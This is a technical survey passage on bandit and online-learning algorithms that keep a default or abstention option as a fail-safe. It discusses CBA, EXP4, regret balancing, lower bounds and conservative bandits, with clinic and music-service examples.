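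For the music service, the bound is about −3,225, or −0.03 per visitor. If every expert's advice lost 0.5 per visitor, a service that had to follow one of them would lose 50,000. The bound doesn't depend on the number of experts. With fewer than 104 visitors, it is useless because it is lower than the worst total the service could get.

With the zero comparator, the distance in the proof is the total weight, which starts at 1. Each unit of reward that the selector loses reduces this total by about *η* on average. As the weights shrink, the selector becomes less likely to show anything.

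The designer can reduce the possible loss by starting with a smaller budget. The table applies the theorem to ten experts with equal starting weights, using the *η* that gives the best guarantee against showing nothing.

| Total starting weight | Possible loss against showing nothing | Possible shortfall against the best expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,225 | 5,300 |
| 0.1 | 1,020 | 19,400 |
| 0.01 | 322 | 95,600 |

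The last row guarantees almost nothing about learning, since no expert can earn more than 100,000. Lattimore's result implies that every algorithm faces a tradeoff of this kind, although CBA's constants may exaggerate it.

### Comparison with EXP4

*Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Eldowa and colleagues, 2024) traces EXP4, the bandit version of the weighted vote, to a 2002 paper by Auer and others. EXP4 keeps a probability for each expert, and these add up to 1. In each round it draws an action from the weighted average of the experts' advice and divides the observed loss by the probability of that action. It then assigns each expert a loss equal to the result times the probability that expert gave to the action. With *N* experts, *K* actions and *T* rounds, its regret to the best expert is at most of order √(*KT* ln *N*) on any sequence. Later algorithms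 replace ln *N* with 1 + ln(*N*/*K*) when there are more experts than actions, and the 2024 paper adds an algorithm whose bound shrinks when the experts give similar advice.

EXP4 can also protect the music service if one of its experts always abstains. According to Pasteris and colleagues, EXP4's bound is essentially the same as CBA's when the comparator's weights add up to 1, with 8*K* + 8 in place of 12*K* + 2. With ten other experts and equal starting probabilities, this limits the loss to about 4,800, or to about 2,600 if the abstaining expert starts with half the probability. EXP4 is therefore about as good as CBA when used only as a fail-safe.

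CBA can guarantee more reward than EXP4 when experts cover different visitors. Suppose one expert recommends jazz to one group of visitors and abstains for everyone else, while another does the same with rock for a separate group. Each would earn 10,000 over the whole run, and the best policy follows both and earns 20,000. CBA can be compared with this policy, because giving both experts a weight of 1 never pushes the weighted confidence above 1. EXP4 has to divide a total probability of 1 among the experts. If it splits this equally between the two, each jazz fan gets jazz only half the time, because the other half goes to the rock expert's vote for showing nothing. The policy EXP4 is compared with therefore earns only 10,000. With ten experts in all and a suitable learning rate for each algorithm, the guaranteed reward is about 13,900 for CBA and 5,300 for EXP4. The gap widens as more experts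 divide the visitors among them.

Earlier algorithms for experts with varying confidence had a different weakness. Their guarantees multiply each round's reward by the comparator's total confidence in that round, so a bad result counts for less if the experts were unsure. But an annoyed visitor harms the music service just as much when its experts were unsure. CBA's guarantee applies to the total reward without this weighting.

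### Covering only the cases worth acting on

Pasteris and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a network that contains two clusters and a scattered background. In the music example, one cluster likes jazz, the other likes rock, and showing nothing is best for visitors in the background. Each expert has a ball, meaning all the people within a certain number of links of a given person. The expert recommends one playlist to everybody in its ball and abstains for everybody else.

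When abstention is built in, the best policy needs two balls, one for each cluster. SpecialistExp, an earlier algorithm for sleeping experts, treats abstaining as an ordinary action. Its guarantee requires exactly one expert to be awake for each visitor, so extra experts must cover the background and recommend "nothing", and their balls must not overlap the two clusters or one another. In the paper's illustration, this takes ten more balls.

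The regret bound grows with the square root of the number of balls, so going from two to twelve multiplies it by √6, or about 2.4. If the network has 100 people, there are at most 10,000 balls to choose from, one for each combination of a centre and a radius. With two balls, CBA's theorem limits the regret to about 13,800 over 100,000 visits. With twelve, the corresponding figure is about 33,900. A service whose best policy earns 0.25 per visit would be sure of a profit in the first case but not in the second. (These figures use the constants in the theorem. A corollary in the paper gives half as much, but that doesn't follow from the theorem.)

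The selector doesn't have to know which balls are right. CBA can also compete with overlapping balls if each has a fractional weight and the weights covering any one person add up to at most 1. Keeping a weight for every ball would be slow in a large network, so Pasteris and colleagues use a tree structure that reduces the work per round from roughly the square of the number of people to slightly more than the number of people.

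They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general. For any *M* separate groups, an adversary can force a regret of order √(*MKT*) relative to the policy that takes the best action in each group, by giving each group its own bandit problem with *T*/*M* rounds. Abstaining doesn't help, because the learner already knows that it is worse than the best playlist. CBA's bound has the same order apart from a logarithmic factor, but the constants differ greatly. For two groups, two playlists and 100,000 visits, the proof of the lower bound gives a regret of only about 60. CBA's actual regret could be anywhere between that and 13,800.

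### Experiments on graphs

Pasteris and colleagues tested CBA on four graphs. In each round, the algorithm received a random node and either chose a class for it or abstained. A choice earned a positive reward if accepted and a negative one if rejected, and the probability of acceptance depended on the node's preferred class. The researchers compared CBA with a separate bandit algorithm for each node, a contextual bandit algorithm that uses similarities between nodes, and GABA-II, an earlier algorithm for bandit problems on graphs. They repeated each experiment 20 times and reported mistakes over time.

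CBA needs a collection of node sets to base its experts on. The researchers tried balls under three distance measures, communities found by a standard clustering method, and sets of nodes on the shortest paths between two other nodes.

Two of the graphs were artificial. One had tightly linked groups of 160 nodes and a background of 480 nodes with few links. The other had four compact clusters at the corners of a square and a widely spread background class centred between them. On both, CBA beat all the other algorithms, and balls based on shortest paths did especially well.

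The third graph was Cora, a citation network, from which they used 2,485 nodes. They treated three of its seven classes as background and turned 15 percent of the other nodes into noise. Here CBA beat GABA-II only when it used communities. Pasteris and colleagues suggest that the data contained too little noise for abstention to matter, and admit that their way of adding noise may not have been the best. On the fourth graph, a network of 7,624 LastFM users in Asia, they tried only communities, the sets that took the least computation. CBA beat the other algorithms there.

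These results support the theoretical claim that CBA does well when its sets match the structure of the data. The artificial graphs had that structure by design, so they are weaker evidence than LastFM. None of the experiments directly tests the fail-safe guarantee. A direct test would give the selector only harmful experts and compare its total reward with zero.

### What abstaining costs and what it reveals

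The music service incurs no loss when it abstains and gains no information from abstaining. Other papers change one or both of these conditions: *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention* (Neu and Zhivotovskiy, 2020), *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017), and *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021).

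| Setting | Cost of abstaining | Seen after abstaining | Seen after acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasteris and colleagues | none | nothing new | result of the chosen action |
| Neu and Zhivotovskiy | less than half a mistake | the right answer | the right answer |
| Cortes and colleagues | at most one mistake | nothing new | the right answer |
| Gangrade and colleagues | counted separately from mistakes | the right answer | nothing new |

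Neu and Zhivotovskiy study yes-or-no predictions where a mistake adds a loss of 1 and abstaining adds a loss of *c*, which is less than 1/2. Suppose ten forecasters predict whether it will rain, and the selector weights them as in Hedge. If the forecasters predicting rain have 70 percent of the weight, Hedge predicts rain with probability 0.7. Their selector instead abstains with probability 0.6, which is twice the minority's share of the weight. When it doesn't abstain, it always predicts what the weighted majority predicts, which here is rain.

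With *c* = 0.4, its expected loss is 0.24 if it rains, compared with 0.30 for Hedge. If it stays dry, the losses are 0.64 and 0.70. The selector saves 0.06 either way, and in general it saves 1 − 2*c* times the minority's share. Hedge pays for learning mainly in rounds when the forecasters disagree, and these are the rounds in which the new selector saves. With a learning rate of 2(1 − 2*c*), the saving covers the cost, and regret to the best of *N* experts is at most

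ln *N* / (2(1 − 2*c*)).

For ten forecasters, this bound is about 5.8 when *c* = 0.4 and 58 when *c* = 0.49, regardless of the number of rounds. Hedge's bound for 10,000 rounds is 107. Neu and Zhivotovskiy prove that no algorithm can improve on the order of their result when *c* is between 1/4 and 1/2. The advantage over Hedge disappears as *c* approaches 1/2. On the scale used by Pasteris and colleagues, a reward of 0 is halfway between the best and worst results, so it corresponds to a cost of exactly 1/2.

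This small regret doesn't make abstention a fail-safe, because it is measured against the best forecaster, and the forecasters in this model can't abstain. If all ten always agree and are wrong 70 percent of the time, the selector never abstains and loses 7,000 over 10,000 rounds. It would have lost 4,000 by abstaining every time. A fail-safe selector needs both the option to abstain and a guarantee that it won't lose much more than it would by always abstaining.

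Cortes and colleagues allow the experts to abstain, so one of the candidates can be an expert that always abstains. The selector can score every expert after answering, but after abstaining it can score only those that also abstained, each of which loses *c*. In one of their examples, a voice assistant asks the user to rephrase a question and gets no feedback on whether its first answer would have been correct. Their algorithm EXP3-ABS corrects for this by dividing each observed loss by the probability of observing it. For *N* experts, its regret is at most √(2(*c*² + 1)*T* ln *N*), even in an adversarial environment. With ten ordinary experts, one that always abstains, *c* = 0.4 and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 236. Always abstaining would lose 4,000, so the algorithm's total expected loss is at most about 4,236, however badly the other ten experts perform.

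The missing answers can bias a simpler selector that compares average losses. Suppose half the questions are short and half are long. Expert 1 gets 10 percent of the short questions wrong and asks for every long one to be rephrased, which counts as a loss of 0.4. Expert 2 gets 40 percent of the short questions wrong but answers every long one correctly. Expert 2's average loss is lower, at 0.20 against 0.25. But if the first few questions are short, Expert 1 looks better and the selector follows it. The selector then abstains on every long question, so Expert 2's correct answers to those questions never enter its estimated loss. That estimate stays near 0.40, and the selector may never switch. Cortes and colleagues show that this bias can make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

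A safe remedy is to use an abstention to update another expert only if that expert is certain to have abstained too. The UCB-GT algorithm also allows the update if past data suggest that the other expert rarely fails to abstain in such cases. When that expert does not abstain, UCB-GT assumes it made no mistake, which encourages the selector to try it. The researchers tested UCB-GT on ten datasets with 2,000 experts, 10,000 rounds and abstention costs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. It had lower regret than the stricter method and a standard bandit algorithm in every case. On most datasets it came close to an idealised selector that always saw the right answer.

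Gangrade and colleagues reverse the feedback, so the selector receives the right answer only when it abstains. Their main example is a small device that can classify an input itself or send it to an accurate model on a remote server. They also mention a doctor who orders more tests instead of making a diagnosis, as do Cortes and colleagues. Which model fits the doctor's case depends on whether the selector receives the test results.

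They count mistakes and abstentions separately. The comparator is the candidate that abstains least often among those that make no mistakes. Such a candidate always exists, because the list includes one that always abstains. Their algorithm, VUE, removes any candidate observed to make a mistake. If the remaining candidates all agree, it follows them. If they disagree, it abstains with a small probability *p* and otherwise gives any of their answers.

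Each time a candidate is wrong in such a round, VUE catches it with probability *p*. If *p* = 0.01, a bad candidate is wrong about 100 times on average before VUE removes it, so ten candidates can cause at most about 1,000 mistakes. Over 100,000 rounds, the deliberate abstentions add at most about 1,000 to the comparator's total. Raising *p* to 0.1 would lower the limit on mistakes to about 100 but raise the limit on extra abstentions to about 10,000. Gangrade and colleagues prove that some such tradeoff is unavoidable as *T* grows. If an algorithm limits its mistakes to order *T*^*μ*, its limit on extra abstentions must grow at least as fast as about *T*^(1 − *μ*).

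In this setting, the selector gets information only by using the fail-safe, so it no longer has to trade caution against learning, but it does have to use the server more often. The guarantee also depends heavily on the comparator being perfect, because VUE permanently removes a candidate after one observed mistake. In tests on image and gas-sensor data, Gangrade and colleagues used 600 classifiers, none of which was free of mistakes, so they had to relax the rule and remove a classifier only when its observed mistakes exceeded a set allowance. This variant of VUE worked well in both tests, but their proofs don't cover it.

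## Online model selection with a default among the candidates

The experts in CBA, EXP4 and VUE give equally good advice whether or not the selector follows them. Online model selection instead involves choosing among candidates that are still learning, called base learners, while making real decisions. For example, the clinic might add two learning programs to its protocol, one that uses only age and blood pressure and one that uses the whole patient record. The simple program learns quickly but may never be very good, while the other might be excellent after several thousand patients.

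### Starved learners

Suppose the protocol earns 0.6 per patient, and a base learner earns 0.4 on each of its first 200 patients and 0.8 on every later one. A clinic that always followed this learner would be 40 points behind the protocol after 200 patients and 1,920 ahead after 10,000. But a selector that judges candidates by past results gives the learner fewer patients because its early results are poor. If the learner's share falls to 2 percent, it takes about 10,000 patients for the learner to be used on 200. The run ends before the learner improves, with its average still at 0.4.

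A small sample gives a noisy but not misleading estimate of how well a fixed candidate performs. A learner changes as it sees more data, so its average over 50 patients describes an early version of it. A more useful measure would be how the learner would have done if followed from the start, but the selector never observes this.

Most later work starts from CORRAL, an algorithm that Agarwal, Luo and colleagues introduced in *Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms* (2016). In each round, it picks one base learner at random and lets it choose the action. Like EXP4, it divides the observed loss by the probability of picking that learner, so a loss of 1 from a learner with probability 0.01 counts as 100. Under exponential weights with a learning rate of 0.05, this would multiply the learner's weight by e^(−5) and cut its probability from 0.01 to less than 0.0001. CORRAL instead multiplies the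 loss of 100 by the learning rate and adds the result to the reciprocal of the probability. The reciprocal rises from 100 to 105, so the probability falls only to about 0.0095 (before a small adjustment to make the probabilities sum to 1). CORRAL also raises the learning rate for a learner whose probability becomes very small, so that the learner can recover quickly if it starts to do well.

*Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL* (Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues, 2020) gives CORRAL's regret with *M* base learners as order √(*MT*) + *M* · *R*(*T*), where *R*(*T*) is the regret bound of the best learner on its own. Achieving this requires setting the learning rate using *R*(*T*), which is usually unknown. Every base learner must also work when CORRAL multiplies its losses by factors like 100, and this has to be proved separately for each type of learner.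 A fixed default meets this second requirement because it doesn't use feedback.

### Regret balancing and elimination

Pacchiano and colleagues propose a selector that doesn't rescale the losses. For each base learner, the designer states a candidate regret bound, which is a claimed limit on how far the learner will fall behind the best policy after the selector has followed the learner for *n* rounds. If the bound for the simple program is 2√*n*, its total reward over its first 400 patients should be at most 40 below what the best policy would have earned on the same patients. A learner is "well-specified" if its bound holds and "misspecified" otherwise. The designer doesn't know which learners are well-specified.

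Each round has three steps:

1. Follow the learner whose claimed regret so far is smallest.
2. Let that learner learn from the result, and update its average reward.
3. Check each remaining claim against the results, and eliminate any learner whose claim must be false.

Step 1 keeps the claims balanced. Suppose the claims are 2√*n* for the simple program and 6√*n* for the complex one. They are equal when the simple program has had nine times as many patients. After 10,000 patients the split is 9,000 to 1,000, and each claim is about 190. If both claims are true, the total regret is at most about 380, compared with 200 for a clinic that used only the simple program. In general, the total is at most about *M* times the smallest claim. Results affect the split only by eliminating learners, so a learner that starts slowly but stays within its claimed limit still gets its share of data.

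The check in step 3 uses the average reward of the best policy, which is unknown but can be bounded from both sides. No learner can do better on average than the best policy, so every learner's average, minus a margin for chance, is a lower limit on it. If a learner's claim is true, its average plus the claimed regret per round plus the margin is an upper limit. When one learner's upper limit is below another's lower limit, the claim behind the upper limit must be false. For a learner *i* with total reward *Uᵢ* over *nᵢ* rounds, claimed regret *Rᵢ* and margin *wᵢ*, the selector eliminates it if some other learner *j* satisfies

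*Uᵢ*/*nᵢ* + *Rᵢ*/*nᵢ* + *wᵢ* < *Uⱼ*/*nⱼ* − *wⱼ*.

Pacchiano and colleagues choose margins that all hold at once with probability 1 − *δ*, so with at least that probability the selector never eliminates a learner whose claimed regret bound holds. The claimed regret per round is large at first and shrinks as *n* grows, so a learner may perform poorly at first but has to improve.

Their main theorem assumes that at least one claim is true. Suppose each claim has the form *d*√*n*, with its own coefficient *d* of at least 1, and that *B* of the *M* claims are false. If *d* is the coefficient of a learner with a true claim, the total regret is at most

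(*M* + 2√*B* · *d*) · *d*√*T*,

plus an allowance for chance that also grows roughly with √*T*. With ten learners, nine false claims and *d* = 5, the main term is 200√*T*, which is 40 times what the good learner would need on its own. Much of the increase comes from balanced play. A learner with a false claim of √*n* gets 25 times as many rounds as a good learner with a true claim of 5√*n*, and it keeps getting them until the check catches it. If every misspecified learner falls behind by a fixed amount per round, the selector eliminates each one after a limited number of rounds. In very long runs, the multiplier is then only about *M*.

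The theorem also assumes that patients are drawn independently from one population. Pacchiano and colleagues relax this assumption for a family of linear models, but the rewards must still follow a fixed rule.

### How a default exposes false claims

A claimed regret bound like 2√*n* is false for the protocol unless the protocol is the best policy. If the best policy has an average reward of 0.70 per patient and the protocol 0.60, the protocol's regret after 10,000 patients is 1,000, but the bound is only 200. The regret of a fixed suboptimal policy grows by the same amount every round, so no bound that grows more slowly than *n* can be valid for it.

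The protocol's results are still useful for checking the other claims. Suppose the protocol averages 0.60 and a learner with a claim of 2√*n* averages 0.40. For a single check at 99 percent confidence, the margin is √(5.3/(2*n*)). (The full procedure checks after every patient, so it needs somewhat wider margins.)

| Patients for each | Claimed regret per patient | Margin | Learner's upper limit | Protocol's lower limit | Learner |
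|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.100 | 0.081 | 0.581 | 0.519 | stays |
| 1,600 | 0.050 | 0.041 | 0.491 | 0.559 | eliminated |

With these margins, the limits cross at about 690 patients each. By then the learner has earned 138 less than the protocol would have on the same patients.

If the designer already knows that the protocol averages 0.60, that figure needs no margin, and the selector doesn't have to give the protocol any patients to confirm it. The learner's upper limit, which is 0.581 after 400 patients, falls below 0.60 after about 330, so the selector eliminates the learner then, with a regret of 66. Lattimore's result still applies, so knowing the protocol's average cannot make the regret to the default constant, but it halves the regret in this example.

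A known average also gives a simple fail-safe guarantee. While the learner remains on the list, its total reward over *n* patients is at least 0.60*n* − 3.63√*n*, because the selector drops it as soon as the total falls below that level. Over 10,000 patients, the clinic can therefore fall at most about 363 below the protocol's expected total. With ten such learners sharing the patients equally, the maximum shortfall is about 1,150. These bounds hold even if the claims are false and the patients are not independent draws.

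The published theorem protects the default much less, because it measures regret against the best policy and multiplies the best true claim by about *M*. If the protocol is the only candidate with a true claim, that claim is linear in *n*. With two candidates and a claim of 0.4*n*, the theorem allows regret of at least 0.8 per patient, which is more than the protocol's reward per patient.

### When the selector eliminates the default

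The same check can remove the default. Suppose the designer also gives the protocol a claim of 2√*n*, and a learner averages 0.80. The gap is again 0.20, so the selector eliminates the protocol after each has treated about 690 patients. In a stationary environment this does no harm as long as the learner keeps performing as well, because the learner is better than the protocol.

Conditions may change, however. Suppose the learner earns 0.80 on each of the first 5,000 patients, then new referral rules bring in different patients and it earns 0.30 on each, while the protocol would still earn 0.60. After 100,000 patients, the clinic is about 27,500 behind the protocol if the selector has eliminated it, but only about 350 behind if the protocol is still available and its average is known. Even then, the selector needs about 4,500 of the new patients to detect the drop, because the learner's early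 results keep its average high. Averaging only recent results would reveal the drop sooner but require wider margins, because there would be fewer results to average.

An eliminated default no longer meets the conditions for a fail-safe, because the selector can't return to it. The designer can prevent elimination by giving the default a regret claim that cannot be false. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so any policy's regret over *n* rounds is at most *n*. If the protocol is known to average 0.60, the best policy can beat it by at most 0.40 per patient, so 0.4*n* is also a valid claim. Either claim puts the protocol's upper limit at about 1 or more, so no learner's rewards can contradict the claim.

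Such a claim also lets the selector keep the default while giving it few patients. With a claim of *n* for the protocol and 2√*n* for the learner, the two claims are equal when the protocol has had only about 200 of 10,000 patients. But fewer patients make the protocol's average less accurate, so the selector takes longer to detect a bad learner. The table shows both effects for one learner with a claim of 2√*n*, using the margins from the example above.

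| Treatment of the protocol | Cost over 10,000 patients if the learner averages 0.80 | Loss before elimination if the learner averages 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim of 2√*n*, can be eliminated | 138 | 138 |
| Claim of 2√*n*, exempt from elimination | 1,000 | 138 |
| Claim of 0.4*n* | 98 | 347 |
| Claim of *n* | 40 | 827 |
| Known average, used only if the learner fails | 0 | 66 |

Exempting the protocol without changing its claim is a mistake, because balanced play then assigns it half the patients forever. Relying on the protocol's known average is the most efficient option, but only while that figure is correct. If the new patients also do worse on the protocol, the selector will compare the learner with an outdated average. A designer who isn't sure of the figure therefore has a reason to keep sending some patients to the protocol.

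### Learning the regret bounds from data

Good claims are hard to find because theoretical regret bounds are usually far too large, and a claim that is too small can get a good learner eliminated. The designer could enter several copies of each learner with different claims, but this lengthens the list and works poorly in practice. *Data-Driven Online Model Selection With Regret Guarantees* (Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile, 2024) removes the need for claims. Its selectors estimate each candidate's regret coefficient, the number *d* for which its regret so far is *d*√*n*.

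In the D³RB algorithm, every candidate can start with a coefficient of 1. The selector follows the candidate with the smallest value of *d*√*n* and runs much the same check as before. If a candidate fails, the selector doubles its coefficient instead of eliminating it. A candidate with a coefficient of 4 gets about one sixteenth as many rounds as one with a coefficient of 1. A related algorithm, ED²RB, calculates the coefficient directly by taking the gap between the candidate's average and the best average, subtracting the margins and multiplying by √*n*. It also limits how quickly a candidate's priority can change, so that a few unusual results don't greatly alter how rounds are divided among the candidates.

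Neither algorithm ever removes the default. If the protocol averages 0.60 and a learner averages 0.80, the protocol's coefficient keeps rising and its share of patients keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Several hundred of the first 10,000 patients would be on the protocol. The result is similar to giving the protocol a linear claim, except that the designer doesn't have to work one out.

The regret of both algorithms is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

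*dM*√*T* + *d*²√(*MT*),

where *d* is the smallest regret coefficient of any candidate. If no available policy is better than the protocol, the protocol's coefficient stays at 1 and the clinic falls behind it by at most order *M*√*T*. The theorem is less helpful if a better policy exists but no learner finds it. Every candidate then has linear regret, so *d* grows with √*T* and the bound becomes useless, though the selector still moves patients towards the candidate with the best average.

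The coefficient *d* describes the actual run rather than an average over runs. This matters because many learners' results vary widely between runs. For example, a learner that explores too little may find the best action at once or settle permanently on a poor one. A selector with several learners can follow whichever has been lucky in the current run, so its average regret can be lower than that of any single learner.

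Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile tested both algorithms in six simulated experiments, each repeated 100 times. The base learners were copies of one algorithm, or versions of it that differed in how much they explored or how many features they used. The table gives the average total regret. "Fixed claims" is regret balancing with several copies of each learner. UCB follows the learner with the highest average reward plus a bonus for uncertainty.

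| Experiment | D³RB | ED²RB | CORRAL | Fixed claims | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five actions, identical learners | 431 | 560 | 5,498 | 6,452 | 574 |
| Five actions, different amounts of exploration | 1,608 | 1,413 | 2,807 | 3,452 | 918 |
| Linear rewards, different amounts of exploration | 1,150 | 1,135 | 2,605 | 3,169 | 3,052 |
| Linear rewards with contexts, different amounts of exploration | 411 | 406 | 1,632 | 1,073 | 1,644 |
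| Linear rewards, different numbers of features | 1,733 | 1,556 | 3,166 | 4,223 | 3,932 |
| Linear rewards with contexts, different numbers of features | 2,347 | 2,365 | 5,294 | 6,258 | 5,718 |

The new algorithms had less than half the regret of fixed claims in every experiment. UCB clearly did best in the second experiment, and in the first, the results varied too much between runs to tell whether it or the new algorithms did better. But UCB did badly in the other four, and it has no guarantee when its arms are learners. These results are good evidence that estimating regret works better than guessing it. They are weaker evidence about fail-safes, because none of the candidates was a fixed default and the environments never changed.

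### What no selector can achieve

The factor *d*² in these bounds comes from the difficulty of the problem, not from a weakness of the algorithms. In 2020, Foster, Krishnamurthy and Luo posed the open problem of whether a selector choosing among larger and larger classes of policies could always do about as well as if it had known from the start which class to use. Marinov and Zimmert (2021) prove in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits* that it can't.

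The small class in their proof contains a single fixed policy, which is in effect a default. In the clinic, this is the protocol, which gives a constant, known reward, and using it reveals nothing about the alternatives. There are also two drugs, exactly one of which would work for each patient, and *k* learned policies that choose between them. Trying either drug on a patient therefore shows how all *k* policies would have done. The selector has to find out whether all of them are no better than a coin toss and slightly worse than the protocol, or one of them is slightly better than the protocol.

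In the earlier calculation based on Lattimore's result, a clinic with one new drug needed about 1/*ε*² patients to detect a difference of *ε*. With *k* policies, it needs about (ln *k*)/*ε*², because some policies look good by luck. Marinov and Zimmert show that with fewer patients the selector can't reliably detect even whether a good policy exists. If the clinic may lose at most *B* compared with the protocol, its possible loss against the best policy therefore rises from about *T*/*B* to about *T*(ln *k*)/*B*. For 10,000 patients and a permitted loss of 100, the possible loss is about 100 with one new drug and about 690 with 1,000 learned policies. These figures again ignore constants.

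The full tradeoff applies to selectors that, like EXP4, choose which policy to follow without using information about the current patient. For selectors that do use this information, Marinov and Zimmert prove only that none can meet the standard in the open problem.

They also show that a selector can reach this limit, apart from logarithmic factors. They use a simpler descendant of CORRAL that Foster, Gentile and colleagues introduced in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021). The designer picks a number *C*. The regret is then of order *C*√*T* to the default, and of order *C*√*T* or (*d*²/*C*)√*T*, whichever is larger, to a learner whose own regret would be *d*√*T*. With *d* = 5 and 10,000 rounds, the scale is as follows:

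| *C* | Regret to the default | Regret to the learner's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2,500 |
| 2.5 | 250 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 500 | 500 |

For two candidates, the actual bounds are three to five times as large. Unlike regret balancing, this selector has a guarantee that holds in an adversarial environment, so it is a reasonable choice for a designer who doubts that next year's patients will resemble last year's. It needs base learners that can handle rescaled losses, as CORRAL does.

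Marinov and Zimmert also prove a limit on protection against change. If a selector's regret to every fixed action is at most of order *C*√(*KT*), then its regret to a policy that switches actions *S* times is at least of order (*S*/*C*)√(*KT*), even if the selector is told when each change occurs. In the proof, an adversary observes the selector's choices. One action is always nearly as good as the best, while the best action is hidden among the others. As soon as the selector has explored just enough to have a chance of finding the best action, the adversary makes a different one the best. The selector incurs regret by exploring in each phase, but the best action changes before it can use the results.

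For *C* = 1, four actions, 100 switches and a million rounds, this is about 200,000. When rewards are random and change at times that don't depend on the selector's actions, other algorithms achieve order √(*SKT*), which is about 20,000. The harder case, where the changes can depend on those actions, is more realistic for a fraud detector, whose opponents adapt to it, than for a clinic.

### Choosing among models that have finished learning

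Starvation isn't a problem if the candidates are pretrained models that no longer change. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2024) study this case in *Contextual Active Model Selection*. Their procedure, CAMS, has a set of pretrained classifiers and a set of policies that each recommend a classifier for the current input. It weights the policies much as Hedge does. CAMS sees the correct answer only when it requests it, and it tries to make few requests. It can then score every classifier, so it gets full feedback in those rounds. It is more likely to request an answer when the classifiers disagree, and it corrects for the missing answers in the same way as EXP3-ABS.

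Liu and colleagues claim that CAMS can recover from "malicious experts", meaning policies that recommend the wrong classifiers. They add one constant policy for each classifier, which recommends that classifier for every input. If all the original policies are bad, CAMS can shift its weight to the constant policy for the best classifier. Their experiment with CIFAR10, a collection of small images in ten categories, had 85 policies and 80 classifiers. Adding 80 constant policies raises the logarithmic part of the regret bound by only about 7 percent.

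The bound is too loose to explain the results, so the evidence for recovery is mainly experimental. For 10,000 images, the bound allows at least 6,800 more mistakes than the best policy makes, and more than 10,000 in the worst case.

Liu and colleagues tested this by giving CAMS only malicious and random policies and comparing it with a version that lacked the constant policies. The four datasets were CIFAR10, gas-sensor readings, patients with spinal conditions, and chemical compounds tested against HIV. On all four, CAMS approached the performance of the best classifier, while the other version did not recover from the bad advice. The paper plots these results as curves but does not give the totals.

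This comparison confirms that the constant policies are responsible for the recovery, but the test was easy because the version without them had no good policy to switch to. The inputs were also random draws from a fixed test set, so the environment was stationary even though the advice was adversarial. A harder test would use policies that give good advice for a few thousand rounds and then bad advice.

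Liu and colleagues also tested CAMS on a mixture of good and bad policies. On the spinal data, 11 of the 17 policies gave malicious or random advice. CAMS made 11 mistakes on 80 patients and requested at most 32 answers, while the closest competitor made 12 mistakes and requested all 80. On CIFAR10, CAMS made 2,348 mistakes with at most 348 answers, and the best competitor made 2,284 with 1,200. CAMS clearly needs fewer answers, but its advantage in accuracy is small or absent in these two cases.

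The constant policies are only partial fail-safes. They are always available and protect CAMS from bad advice about which classifier to use, but each one relies on a learned classifier, so none of them helps if every classifier is wrong about the same inputs. To cover that case, the designer would have to add a candidate that doesn't depend on the training data, such as a radiologist for the spinal patients.

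## Keeping the running total close to the default's

In the last section, a clinic that knew the protocol's average dropped a bad learner after about 330 patients, having lost 66 points. That loss averages less than 0.01 points per patient over 10,000 patients. But the clinic's results for those first 330 were a third worse than the protocol's, and few hospital boards would wait for the average to recover.

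Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, ask what a selector can learn if it may never fall far behind the default, even briefly. Their example is a company that earns a little from each click on its website and wants to try new designs. It needs the cash for its daily operations, so it cannot let revenue drop more than 10 percent below what the current design would have earned. If the default earns *μ*₀ per round on average, the total after every round *t* must be at least

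(1 − *α*)*μ*₀*t*,

where *α* is the fraction the company is willing to risk, here 0.1.

A guarantee that covers only the final total is weaker. Suppose the default earns 0.5 per visitor and the company expects 10,000 visitors. A selector that earned nothing from the first 1,000 and then switched to the default would finish with 4,500, which is 90 percent of the default's 5,000. But after the first 1,000 visitors it would have nothing where the rule requires 450, and the company might already have missed a payroll. Lattimore's algorithms for trading regret to one action against regret to the others can protect the final total, but they explore too much at the start.

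### A budget for exploration

Wu and colleagues track a budget, the total reward earned so far minus the total required. With a default reward of 0.5 and *α* = 0.1, each round adds 0.45 to the required total. A default round therefore raises the budget by 0.05, and a round that earns nothing lowers it by 0.45. Ninety default rounds add 4.5 to the budget, enough to offset ten rounds that earn nothing.

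Under the naive plan, BudgetFirst, the selector plays only the default until the budget covers the most that an ordinary bandit algorithm might lose over the whole run, then switches to that algorithm. If that maximum loss is 200, the selector has to play the default 4,000 times first. If one of the new designs is 0.1 better than the default, the selector loses 400 by waiting, twice the loss the budget was meant to cover.

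Conservative UCB, the paper's better algorithm, explores as soon as it has enough margin for a single step. For each action, it keeps a range that very probably contains the action's true average reward. Like ordinary UCB, it picks the action with the highest upper limit. Before playing that action, it calculates the least total reward it could have afterward by adding the action's lower limit to the lower limits for all its past plays. If the sum meets the requirement for this round, it plays the action. Otherwise, it plays the default.

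An untested action has a lower limit of 0, so in the example the selector plays the default nine times, which earns 4.5, and explores in the tenth round, when the requirement is also 4.5. If the new action does well, its lower limit eventually passes 0.45. From then on, playing it adds to the budget, and the selector rarely has to play the default.

The requirement applies to the average rewards of the chosen actions, so an unlucky run of clicks does not count as a violation. The probability that it holds in every round is at least 1 − *δ*, because it can fail only if one of the ranges does not contain the true average.

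### What the protection costs

With *K* alternatives to the default and *T* rounds, the regret of Conservative UCB to the best action is at most of order

√(*KTL*) + *KL*/(*αμ*₀),

where *L* grows with the logarithm of *T*. Ordinary UCB already has the first term, so the second is the price of staying close to the default. BudgetFirst instead multiplies the first term by 1/(*αμ*₀), which is 20 in the example.

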